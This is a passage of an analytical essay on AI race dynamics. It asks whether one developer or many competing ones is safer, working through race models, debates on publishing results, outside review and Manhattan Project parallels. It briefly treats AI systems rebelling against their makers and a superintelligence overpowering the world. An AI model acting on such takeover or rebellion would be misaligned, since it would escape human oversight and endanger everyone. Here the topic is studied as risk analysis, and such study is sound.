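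Yudkowsky did not accept that a successful project would end in tyranny. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he answered the charge that he wanted a god to rule over everyone. He pictured a good superintelligence that would set up a world that works by better rules, fade into the background, and disappear when people no longer needed it. That may be a fine outcome, but it does little to answer Critch and Hanson, because competitors have to decide how to react before they can see the result, with only the builders' assurances to go on.

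Critch's objection is strongest if governments can act in time. If the first capable AI is a few weeks ahead of a reckless competitor, a process involving parliaments and treaties may be too slow. With a lead of two years, that process has a good chance of working, and the case for acting alone is weak. An enforced agreement could also serve the purpose of a pivotal act before anyone has built a superintelligence, and then nobody would need an AI able to overpower the rest of the world.

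Some people hope to avoid pivotal acts by having many AIs of similar strength. Sam Altman and Elon Musk gave this reason when they founded OpenAI in 2015. Altman argued that most people are good and together can contain the bad ones, and that many AIs could likewise stop an occasional bad actor. He was betting on the first case in Yudkowsky's table. Having many AIs works against a criminal who misuses one of them, but much less well if the same training fault has made most of them untrustworthy.

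### Secrecy, care and time

Even without a pivotal act, a small team might have a better chance of getting a difficult design right, partly because everyone in it can share the same standard of care. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of going to an AI project that was about to destroy the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe. He thought the builders, who did not have to be at his own institute, would need far more concern than he saw in any existing project and would have to apply it from the start. If he is right, adding brilliant partners who care less can make the result worse, because one carelessly built component can ruin the whole design.

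Another reason is time pressure. In the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Yudkowsky wrote that researchers cannot see what the problem requires until they stop thinking about their rivals and about time running out. That will be difficult for researchers on a project with customers and quarterly results, or in a public programme whose minister has promised results before an election.

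The third reason for a small team is secrecy. A discovery about how to make AI more capable helps careless developers at least as much as careful ones, and it is easier to keep secret among thirty people than among three thousand. But secrecy also holds back warnings, like the control rod measurements that apparently never reached Chernobyl's operators. A small team that discovers a dangerous fault in a common training method would have to warn its competitors, which may reveal how advanced its own work is.

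Safe Superintelligence Inc. comes closest to testing the idea. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that a safe superintelligence would be its first and only product. They wanted a small team that would advance AI capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and said that having no product cycles would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. Within three months, the company had raised $1 billion with about ten employees. It raised another $2 billion in the spring of 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion.

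The company avoided product deadlines and had still released nothing by late 2025, but it faced competition. Meta tried to buy it and, when that failed, hired its chief executive, Gross, in the summer of 2025. Sutskever took over the post. In an interview that November, he said he was less sure about going straight to superintelligence without releasing anything on the way. He now put more weight on releasing AI step by step because, he said, people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI and it is useful to show it to them. The founder of the best-known small team had thus moved some way towards the view that people outside have to be involved before the final step.

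This is only one case, and it is unfinished, but it shows that a small team can raise a great deal of money without selling anything. It is unclear whether the team's safety work is ahead of its capabilities, since the company had published almost nothing about either by then.

### Can a careful team finish first?

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, raised two practical objections to Yudkowsky's plan in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. As Legg understood it, the plan was to find an extremely robust solution to the friendly AI problem first and build a powerful AI afterwards. Legg argued that someone who works on safety without a concrete design for an AI will probably miss important things. He also argued that solving the safety problem will take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who works in this order is unlikely to build one first.

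Yudkowsky answered that the two problems are one and cannot be researched separately, because a friendly AI is an AI whose designer has ruled out large parts of the space of solutions as unstable. Legg replied that this made matters worse. It meant that one small group out of many was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, and he thought such a group would probably not affect the future at all. Another commenter concluded that, if so, everyone was doomed.

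A more hopeful suggestion in the same discussion was that the careful group might combine its theory with somebody else's powerful AI if both were finished around the same time. A small safety team could then succeed without winning any race, but only if its theory fit that AI, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could add safety to a design so late.

Legg's prediction has held up well so far. Developers have built very capable AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. The small group did not build these systems first, and in early 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that it would prioritize influencing policy and public opinion. The strongest models come from companies that have thousands of employees, answer to investors, and work on capability and safety at the same time. Legg was also right that experiments on real systems reveal problems that theorists had not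 thought of. But this does not show that the companies' approach will be good enough for a superintelligence, which was Yudkowsky's worry.

A careful team that is losing may be tempted to drop some of its precautions. The researcher Carl Shulman wrote under the same essay that this reasoning isn't wrong in itself, but becomes dangerous when people apply it in a biased way. In an invented example, the careful team's AI has a 60% chance of being safe, but the team has only a 20% chance of finishing first, and it believes its rival's AI would have a 10% chance of being safe. The chance that the first AI is safe is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 20%. If the team cut corners, it would have a 60% chance of finishing first, with an AI that has a 40% chance of being safe. This raises the total to 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 28%. Cutting corners therefore looks like the responsible choice, but that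 conclusion could be wrong if the team is biased and underestimates how safe its rival's AI would be.

But suppose the team has misjudged its rival, whose AI actually has a 50% chance of being safe. If the team stays careful, the total is 52%, and if it hurries, the total is only 44%. Every team has a motive to think badly of its competitors, because this justifies what it already wants to do. If the competitors reason the same way about the team, the result is an AI race that none of them wanted.

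### Hanson on shared progress

Hanson's main disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether a small team could get so far ahead. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools, and then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. It would be hard to find a small group with a better head start on a general technology. Yet the head start did not let the team take over. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

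Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a key idea, and that the small insights usually come from a large community of builders and users. He did not think Engelbart had missed a key idea. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not sped up his team's invention of new tools enough, whereas an AI that improves its own ability to do research would get a much higher return on each improvement.

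They then argued about what makes an AI capable. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the huge number of separate things it has learned. If progress comes mainly from content, developers with common standards can share it, and the industry advances together without one project leaving the rest far behind. One team could pull far ahead only through a long series of powerful insights about architecture. Even 20 insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by only about a million (2^20), which Hanson considered nowhere near enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky expected sharing to be difficult because two AIs with different designs that each learn what an apple is will store the idea in what amount to different languages.

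Today's language models partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and developers have come much closer that way than he expected. But the raw data is mostly human writing, which fits his claim that an AI would need to inherit large parts of what people have already worked out. Sharing knowledge between AIs has also proved easier than Yudkowsky thought, because it can be passed on as text. Developers routinely train one model on another's answers, even when the two differ internally. Ideas spread quickly between companies as researchers change jobs, and several companies have leading models of roughly similar ability. So far, this is much closer to what Hanson expected than to a single small team getting far ahead. That could change if one company's AI takes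 over the research and the company keeps the results to itself, because departing employees would no longer take its discoveries to competitors.

Hanson also distinguished two meanings of "friendly". Project friendliness is about how the winners of a race treat the losers. Here he recommended familiar economic remedies, such as sharing information, joining forces and buying shares in one another. If two AI companies each own 40% of the other, the one that loses the race loses much less, so both have less reason to rush. Product friendliness is about whether the AI cooperates with its makers or rebels. Hanson thought developers already had fairly strong reasons to prevent a rebellion, though perhaps not strong enough if the damage would fall mostly on others. He therefore wanted them to show they could pay for any harm, perhaps through insurance, like the owner of a dangerous dog. Insurers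 who feared a claim would insist on tests and slow development down.

Insurance could work well for break-ins like those of 2026, but not for extinction, because no company could pay for that and nobody would be left to make a claim. An insurer would have the right incentives only if regulators made it charge in advance for the risk of catastrophe.

Yudkowsky said that his concern was product friendliness, and that it was a mathematical problem before it was a social one. If nobody knows how to build an AI that keeps exactly the right goals through a billion changes to itself, then well-meaning people are helpless, regardless of who owns shares in whom. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky should convince other researchers of this, since they would then work on the problem too and hold back until they had a solution. This has happened in part. Many researchers now take the danger seriously, but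 agreeing that it exists does not by itself make anyone hold back. OpenAI released a stronger model about two months after it had supported Amodei's call for a slowdown.

According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson still thought it was the wrong time to put much effort into the risk, because people would know more about the problem later. This follows from his view that progress will be gradual and shared, leaving time to react, but waiting would be a fatal mistake if Yudkowsky's view were correct.

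### How much to publish

Broad collaboration normally involves publishing results, and the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander argued against that in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* He was responding to the founding of OpenAI, which had just promised to make its work available to everyone. Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests saves years. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers understand the stakes and join him. If he then publishes what they find, Dr. Amoral can use it to launch while Dr. Good is still testing, so the least careful developer determines how fast AI advances.

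Alexander accepted that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and people can easily control it. The main danger is then that one company gains too much power, and giving everybody the same AI prevents this. But he thought that competitors and governments also protect societies against monopolies, and that an unfair distribution of AI would be much less bad than extinction. He was perhaps too relaxed about unfair distribution. He imagined Google taking over the world and asked whether its co-founder would really be a worse ruler than some existing ones. This comparison is less reassuring to someone who expects such a takeover to produce a lasting dictatorship.

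His argument also depends on how much Dr. Amoral can do with what he downloads. A published paper on training methods is of limited use to someone without a data centre. Releasing a finished model is far more dangerous, because running a model is much cheaper than training one, and people can remove much of its safety training at little cost.

Sutskever read Alexander's essay within weeks. In a January 2016 email, which OpenAI published years later, he summarized its argument and concluded that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was fine not to share the science, though sharing was still useful in the meantime for recruiting and other purposes. Musk agreed. OpenAI did become much less open, and when it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and nearly everything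 about its training. Critics suspect commercial motives, which would also have favored secrecy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a more systematic analysis in 2017, which distinguished openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected openness about science and code to be mostly good in the short run, because more people would benefit from AI sooner. He was less sure about the long run, because openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolize the technology but also narrows the gap between competitors. A developer that is a year ahead can spend six months on extra safety tests and still be first, but one that is a month ahead cannot. Bostrom more clearly favoured openness about safety techniques, which helps every developer to be careful, and about goals, which lets others see what a project is trying to do.

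Bostrom's distinction removes much of the conflict between Alexander and the advocates of openness. Dr. Good can publish his method for detecting a deceptive AI and keep his method for training a more capable AI secret. Some results, though, advance both safety and capability. Training language models on human ratings began as safety research, but it also turned chatbots into products that hundreds of millions of people use.

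Ben Goertzel, who started the open-source AI project OpenCog and for a time directed research at Yudkowsky's institute, wanted to develop even the core of a general AI in public. He agrees with the pessimists that probably no method will ever guarantee that such an AI is friendly, but he argues that people can improve the odds without either throttling its development or plunging ahead blindly. For instance, they can let an AI learn ethics through rich contact with people, and keep the first stages of self-improvement slow, with many humans taking part. An open project also lets outsiders find faults its developers have missed.

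This is a good argument for openness while the AI is weak and its faults are harmless. But Goertzel has no convincing answer to Dr. Amoral, who can copy an open project and leave out the slow, careful stages. Goertzel would need a way to stop reckless copies, which would take the kind of power or agreement that advocates of open development usually distrust.

### Who may launch and who may check

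"Broad collaboration" can mean that many groups have the power to launch a superintelligence, or that many people have to approve a launch. These have opposite effects on the risk. Suppose each of ten teams has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous AI for a safe one. If any team can launch on its own judgement, the chance that at least one launches a dangerous AI by mistake is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Hanson also saw this problem, and thought the danger came from the most biased project leaders. Bostrom and two colleagues later called it the unilateralist's curse.

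Now suppose there is only one project, but three out of five reviewers have to approve the launch, and each has the same 5% chance of making the mistake. If they err independently, the chance that at least three are wrong is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a team that judges its own work. The real improvement would be smaller, because reviewers who see the same evidence and share the same theories tend to make the same mistakes. That is a reason to include reviewers from outside the project, some of whom expect it to fail, since a small team with a shared outlook is less likely to notice what it has overlooked.

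The incidents of 2026 support this, since Anthropic's own review missed a break-in that was discovered only when the company prepared records for METR. Outside checking doesn't require a large or public project. METR's investigators worked with confidential data inside Anthropic, and a team of thirty could submit to the same kind of review if it gave the reviewers enough access and agreed beforehand to stop when they objected.

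Checking for mistakes does not settle whether the team has the right to act. If the small-team argument is correct, a few dozen people would decide what risk everyone else has to run, and perhaps which values a superintelligence would promote. To keep the programmers from choosing the values, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should follow humanity's better-informed wishes, with the programmers' wishes counting no more than anyone else's. The team would still decide how much risk to take. If it launched an AI that it believed had a 90% chance of being safe, it would be accepting a 10% chance of killing eight billion people, hardly any of whom had a say. Its members could answer that refusing to launch also imposes a risk on everyone if a more careless competitor is about to finish. But outsiders can judge that answer only if they know how close the competitor is, and a secret team would have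 difficulty showing them.

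## Models and experiments on one developer against several

People who want a single developer often argue that competitors cut corners on safety to finish first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this argument into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). In one later model, though, extra competitors make the race safer, and in another it often helps if the teams know how far ahead their rivals are.

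### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

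Now suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ.

1. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team has to choose a safety level below s − Δ, because it must make up for its lower capability.
2. If the second team overtakes, its payoff is therefore at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s.
3. Overtaking pays only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.
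4. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e before the second team has a reason to overtake. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader chooses Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's AI has a 20% chance of being safe. At e = 0.5 the chance is 40%, and at e = 0.2 the leader can take every precaution.

Armstrong and his co-authors draw the teams' capabilities at random and average over the draws. If capabilities lie between 0 and 1, the capabilities of n teams divide that interval into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the average lead is 1/(n + 1). At e = 1 this is also the expected safety, which is one third for two teams and one sixth for five. The chance of disaster is then 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

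Reducing enmity also lowers the risk. At e = 0.5, the formula gives a 42% chance of disaster for two teams and 67% for five. Five moderately hostile teams are about as safe as two that hate each other. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but under the model, merging five moderately hostile companies into two bitterly opposed blocs would barely reduce the risk.

### When knowing more is dangerous

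Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by the effect of information. They compared teams that know every team's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know neither. They think the last case is close to reality, because an organization may know its staff and budget without knowing how hard it is to build the AI.

A team that knows nothing about the n teams' capabilities, which range from 0 to µ, has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting its safety level s by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the value of winning over losing if there is no disaster. The same cut adds ε/n to the risk that the team wins and causes a disaster. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), so with two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half.

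The table applies the formulas for all three cases at e = 1. When capabilities range from 0 to 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as the gap in capability between the best and worst possible teams. When capabilities range up to 4, skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

| Range of capabilities | Teams | Disaster if nobody knows any capability | Disaster if each team knows its own | Disaster if everyone knows all |
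|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0 to 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0 to 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Information does harm because close competitors learn that they are close. In the first row, two teams that don't know their capabilities choose 50% safety. If they did know, the leader would choose more than 50% only with a lead above 0.5, which happens in one race out of four. In the other three, it would choose less.

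The difference between the last two columns has a similar cause. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, so there is much danger only if a weak team wins, which requires all the teams to be weak. When every team knows every other team's capability, there is danger whenever the top two are close, even if both are strong. This also explains an exception to the rule that more teams are worse. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters enough, extra teams make a weak winner less likely. With capabilities from 0 to 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

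Critics have objected to how the model picks a winner. If two teams are level, each has a 50% chance, but if one cuts its safety by a thousandth, its chance jumps to 100%. The blog post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* attributes the harm from information to this jump, because when teams know less, their expected chance of winning changes gradually instead. Real races probably have few such jumps, since nobody knows exactly who will win and the company that comes second may still earn a great deal. The post also points out that a team might prefer a rival's safe victory to an accident by either side, which would give it less reason to hurry.

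*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models a race in which a lead makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A number m measures how decisive a lead is. A team that is 0.1 ahead wins 62% of the time when m = 5 and 88% of the time when m = 20. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which m is infinite and any lead guarantees victory.

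Information now has two opposing effects. Teams that discover a wide gap between them compete less, while teams that discover they are close cut more corners. The second effect is stronger only in decisive races. In an example from the preliminary draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), full information is more dangerous than private information only when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6, the value at which a team that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65% of the time. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private or full information, but companies that publish their models' test scores can hardly return to ignorance.

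This matters for outside reviews like METR's, which reveal how fast a company is moving. In this model, such a review would make a race with a clear leader less intense but could make a close race more intense, and several companies are currently close. That risk has to be weighed against the value of what reviewers learn about safety, which the model leaves out.

A wide gap can also raise the risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that has fallen behind holds off on using a risky technology until it catches up, if it is not very capable or is only moderately hostile to the leader. According to Emery and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

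The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. If the losing team's AI can cause a disaster too, the race becomes more dangerous, partly because teams that are behind tend to be the least careful. Each team also has less reason to take precautions when others share the benefit.

### Can extra competitors help?

In the model in Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, two is the worst possible number of competitors. Each player decides how loosely to restrict its own AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that kills everyone, so the least careful player determines the risk. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and a player with a stronger AI is more likely to win it.

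All players end up equally reckless. A player who is more careful than the rest gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, because somebody else is already taking the larger risk.

The chance of catastrophe depends on the number of players N, on how much the strength of an AI affects who wins (α), and on the value of the prize compared with the loss from a catastrophe (π). In Polborn's main example, where the risk rises in proportion to looseness, it is

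1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)].

If the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe and α = 3, the formula gives 6.7% for two players, 4.5% for five and 2.6% for ten. With α = 30, the figures are 42%, 32% and 21%. A lone developer would be safer than any of these groups because it has no competitors.

The risk falls with more players because each has less to gain from recklessness. A slightly stronger AI is less likely to turn a loss into a win against nine rivals than against one. But a catastrophe, the main downside of recklessness, is just as bad for a player whether it kills one competitor or nine.

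This result depends on the extra players being no keener to win than the existing ones, because the keenest player determines how reckless everyone is. If a third player joins the two in the first example and values winning half as much as avoiding a catastrophe, instead of a tenth as much, the risk rises from 6.7% to 22%. A larger group is more likely to include such a player. The figures also assume that the players settle on the safest of the possible outcomes, but there is always another in which each player is as reckless as possible because the others are.

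A later model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), has firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed, and the risk of doom rises. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that merging firms can help in some circumstances, and so can a cautious public project that joins the race.

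The two results are compatible because the models describe different trade-offs. In the earlier model, restrictions require no resources and only the most reckless player affects the outcome. In the later one, safety uses resources that a firm could have used to move faster. The later model seems closer to the situation of today's AI companies, which must divide a limited supply of chips between safety research and everything else.

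### A prize for one and a danger for all

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A lab that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all.

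Slowing down helps because safety research continues in the meantime. In the model, a year of that research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two thirds.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
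| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| The common rule that is best for the labs as a group | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The row for three racing labs is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then adjusted the importance of arriving early until three labs chose to spend 50%. The other rows show what the model implies if that assumption is right.

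A lab in a race needs a larger safety gain to justify a month's delay than it would under a common rule. If it slows down alone, it loses 0.25% of its expected payoff by waiting longer and another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. With three labs, its delay also brings only a third of the safety that a delay by all three would. It will therefore accept the delay only if a month's delay by everyone would raise the chance of survival by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%, of its current value. Under a common rule, no lab's chance of the prize changes, so an improvement of 0.25% is enough.

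One lab therefore achieves little by slowing down alone. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only from 75% to 57%. A lab with no competitors would choose the same pace as the common rule, according to the same formula. So a binding rule for several labs could provide the safety that people hope to get from a lone developer, but the White House Accord that six companies signed in September is voluntary and does not limit speed.

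Publishing everything would also work in this model. If every lab immediately shared each capability discovery, nobody could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that any delay in publishing, or any secret research, would bring back part of the race. The model also leaves out developers like Scott Alexander's Dr. Amoral, who copies what others publish and skips the tests. All of Gan's labs fear catastrophe equally, and none is a foreign rival.

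The results are sensitive to the starting assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain than in the baseline. Gan also attributes less of that gain to removing the contest for the prize. In the baseline, removing the contest closes 91% of the gap if it is done first, but only 39% if the labs already take the full danger of their own research into account. In the 25% case, these figures fall to 69% and 20%. If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, the model cannot reproduce three labs that each spend 50%.

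The model's most important assumption is that extra time makes AI safer. If safety research had no benefit, slowing down in the model would only mean living longer with a dangerous AI, so neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. Someone who thinks no superintelligence can be safe should therefore not expect the 6%. The model also counts only the danger up to the end of the period, because it assumes that an AI still under control by then can help align its successors.

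### How people behave in an artificial race

All these models assume that developers calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play such a race online. They recruited 471 participants through the platform Prolific and paired each with a competitor; 340 participants finished.

In each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but could lose everything from the race. The probability of this rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the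 90% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 45% chance of losing everything.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitude to risky gambles would influence how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction.

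The title's claim comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers excluded each player's first move (p = 0.113). Falling behind had no significant effect in a simpler analysis that did not separate cases by the players' previous choices. After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect of falling behind was to lower the odds of choosing it again.

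The evidence that people copy their opponents is stronger. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had done so, or 2.4 times in the simpler analysis. But the association fell just short of statistical significance in the kind of analysis the researchers had planned beforehand (p = 0.057), and they warn that such associations do not show that one move caused the next.

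The experiment cannot show whether a single developer would be more careful than several competing ones, because every participant had a rival. The danger also affected only the winner, whereas a real catastrophe would kill the losers too. People who stand to lose £2 may behave differently from the managers of a company whose mistake could end humanity, although those managers also have far more to gain.

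### What the models leave out

A lone developer does well in these models mainly because it can make its AI safe if it chooses to. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team without rivals would take maximum precautions (s = 1), and its AI would then be certain to be safe. This leaves out the problem that worries Yudkowsky, who doubts that anyone knows which precautions would work. A developer under no pressure to hurry would have more time, but it would still lack that knowledge.

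Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lone developer takes every precaution it can think of, but nobody outside checks its work, and the precautions succeed half the time. Suppose also that two competitors would succeed 80% of the time if they took every precaution, because of outside scrutiny and each other's criticism. In the race with capabilities from 0 to 4, where everyone knows everything, the winner's average safety level is 77%. The chance of a safe AI is then 0.77 × 0.8, or about 62%, compared with 50% for the lone developer. With capabilities from 0 to 1, the average safety level drops to 33%, and the competitors' chance is only about 27%. So even a poorly checked lone developer can be the better choice if competition reduces precautions enough.

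None of these models includes the effect of scrutiny on safety, which nobody has measured. The models also assume that developers know how much risk they are taking. A lone developer that believes its AI is 95% safe, when the true figure is 50%, has no competitor pressuring it to rush, but it may also have nobody to notice the error. In 2026, Anthropic searched its records for break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed one. A sole developer could not learn from a competitor in this way, so it would have to rely more on outside reviewers to find problems.

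The number of developers is also fixed in the models, but in reality someone would have to reduce it. Companies might merge voluntarily, or a government might force them into a national project. If a national project frightens another country into starting its own, two hostile states will be racing each other. A lone developer's success also may not be good for everyone. At e = 1, a rival's safe AI is worth nothing to the losing teams, so even a project with no risk of disaster would leave them as badly off, by their own standards, as a catastrophe would.

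## The Manhattan Project as a model

In 1942 the United States government brought all American work on the atomic bomb into a single project. Several universities had been doing the research, partly out of fear that Germany would build one first. The army took over, and in September it put an engineer, General Leslie Groves, in charge. Less than three years later the project had a working bomb, and people who want a national AI project often cite this success.

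### What the money bought

The project has two main official histories, *The New World* by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson (1962) and *Manhattan: The Army and the Atomic Bomb* by Vincent Jones (1985). The project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, more than $30 billion in today's money. At its peak in mid-1944, it employed over 125,000 people, about two-thirds of them construction workers.

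Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, received 63% of the Manhattan Project's money, and the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State received 21%. Los Alamos in New Mexico, where Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs, received about 4%. Most of the rest of the project existed to produce less than 100 kilograms of uranium and plutonium for the first three bombs.

The metal for a bomb was hard to get. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and it is chemically almost identical to the rest. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so the project had to make it in reactors. In May 1942 the scientists in charge knew of five methods for producing one material or the other and could not tell which was best. They recommended developing all five, because a wrong choice might have given Germany the lead. By the end of the year, they had narrowed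 the full-scale effort to three.

All three ran into serious trouble. The magnets in the first uranium plant short-circuited in 1943, and the manufacturer had to rebuild them. The second plant was meant to push uranium gas through a barrier with microscopic holes, but for a long time nobody could make one that worked. Groves added a fourth method in 1944. No single uranium method was enough, so Oak Ridge ran three in sequence. The first raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to 0.9%, the second eventually to about 23%, and the last to more than 80%.

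The first Hanford reactor started in September 1944 and lost all its power within a day. It was producing a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons, and earlier reactors had run at too low a power for anyone to notice this effect. The chemical company DuPont, which built the reactor, had installed 2,004 fuel channels, although the physicists' design needed only about 1,500. Filling the extra channels with fuel overcame the effect of the xenon. Yudkowsky worries about this kind of problem, which appears only at full scale. In this case, DuPont had left a margin for unforeseen problems, and the reactor failed harmlessly by shutting down.

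### A change of plan at Los Alamos

Los Alamos first planned to use a gun design for both the uranium and plutonium bombs. The gun would fire one piece of metal into another to form a mass large enough for a chain reaction. In the spring of 1944, Emilio Segrè's group tested the first plutonium from a reactor and found that it contained plutonium-240, an isotope that splits by itself and releases neutrons. These neutrons would start the reaction before the pieces had come together, and the bomb would blow itself apart with very little force. No gun was fast enough to prevent this, so Oppenheimer gave up the plutonium gun in July.

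The alternative was implosion, which squeezes a ball of plutonium with explosives on all sides. Seth Neddermeyer had been studying it since 1943, at first with a small group and little support. In August 1944 Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around it, with one new division for explosives and another for the physics of the weapon. Implosion worked in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, a year after Oppenheimer had abandoned the plutonium gun design.

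The laboratory could change course so quickly because Segrè's measurement was hard to dispute, one director could reassign people, and someone had kept working on a less popular idea. An AI project could copy the last two. It would have more trouble getting a measurement that showed as clearly that its main approach to alignment had failed.

### Compartments and the colloquium

"Compartmentalization of knowledge, to me, was the very heart of security", Groves wrote in his memoirs. He wanted people to know only what they needed for their own jobs. Most workers at Oak Ridge learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima.

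At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium where the scientific staff could hear about problems from every part of the laboratory. Groves disliked it but allowed it, because the scientists thought they could not design the bomb without it. They had also resisted his plan to make them army officers.

The physicist Richard Feynman described how compartmentalization nearly caused an accident. Segrè visited Oak Ridge and found workers storing uranium solutions without knowing that water makes a chain reaction possible with much less uranium. The army had not wanted to tell them what the material was for. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the danger and to tell the officers that the laboratory could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there understood the physics. The officers agreed, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

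Groves's precautions did not keep the secret from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and at least two other people there passed on information. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. A month earlier, the CIA had thought 1953 was the most likely date for it.

Even with the leaked bomb design, the Soviet Union needed four years to build the reactors and factories. Someone who steals an AI model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, has a finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. An AI project would therefore lose its lead much faster after the same kind of leak.

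### After Germany's defeat

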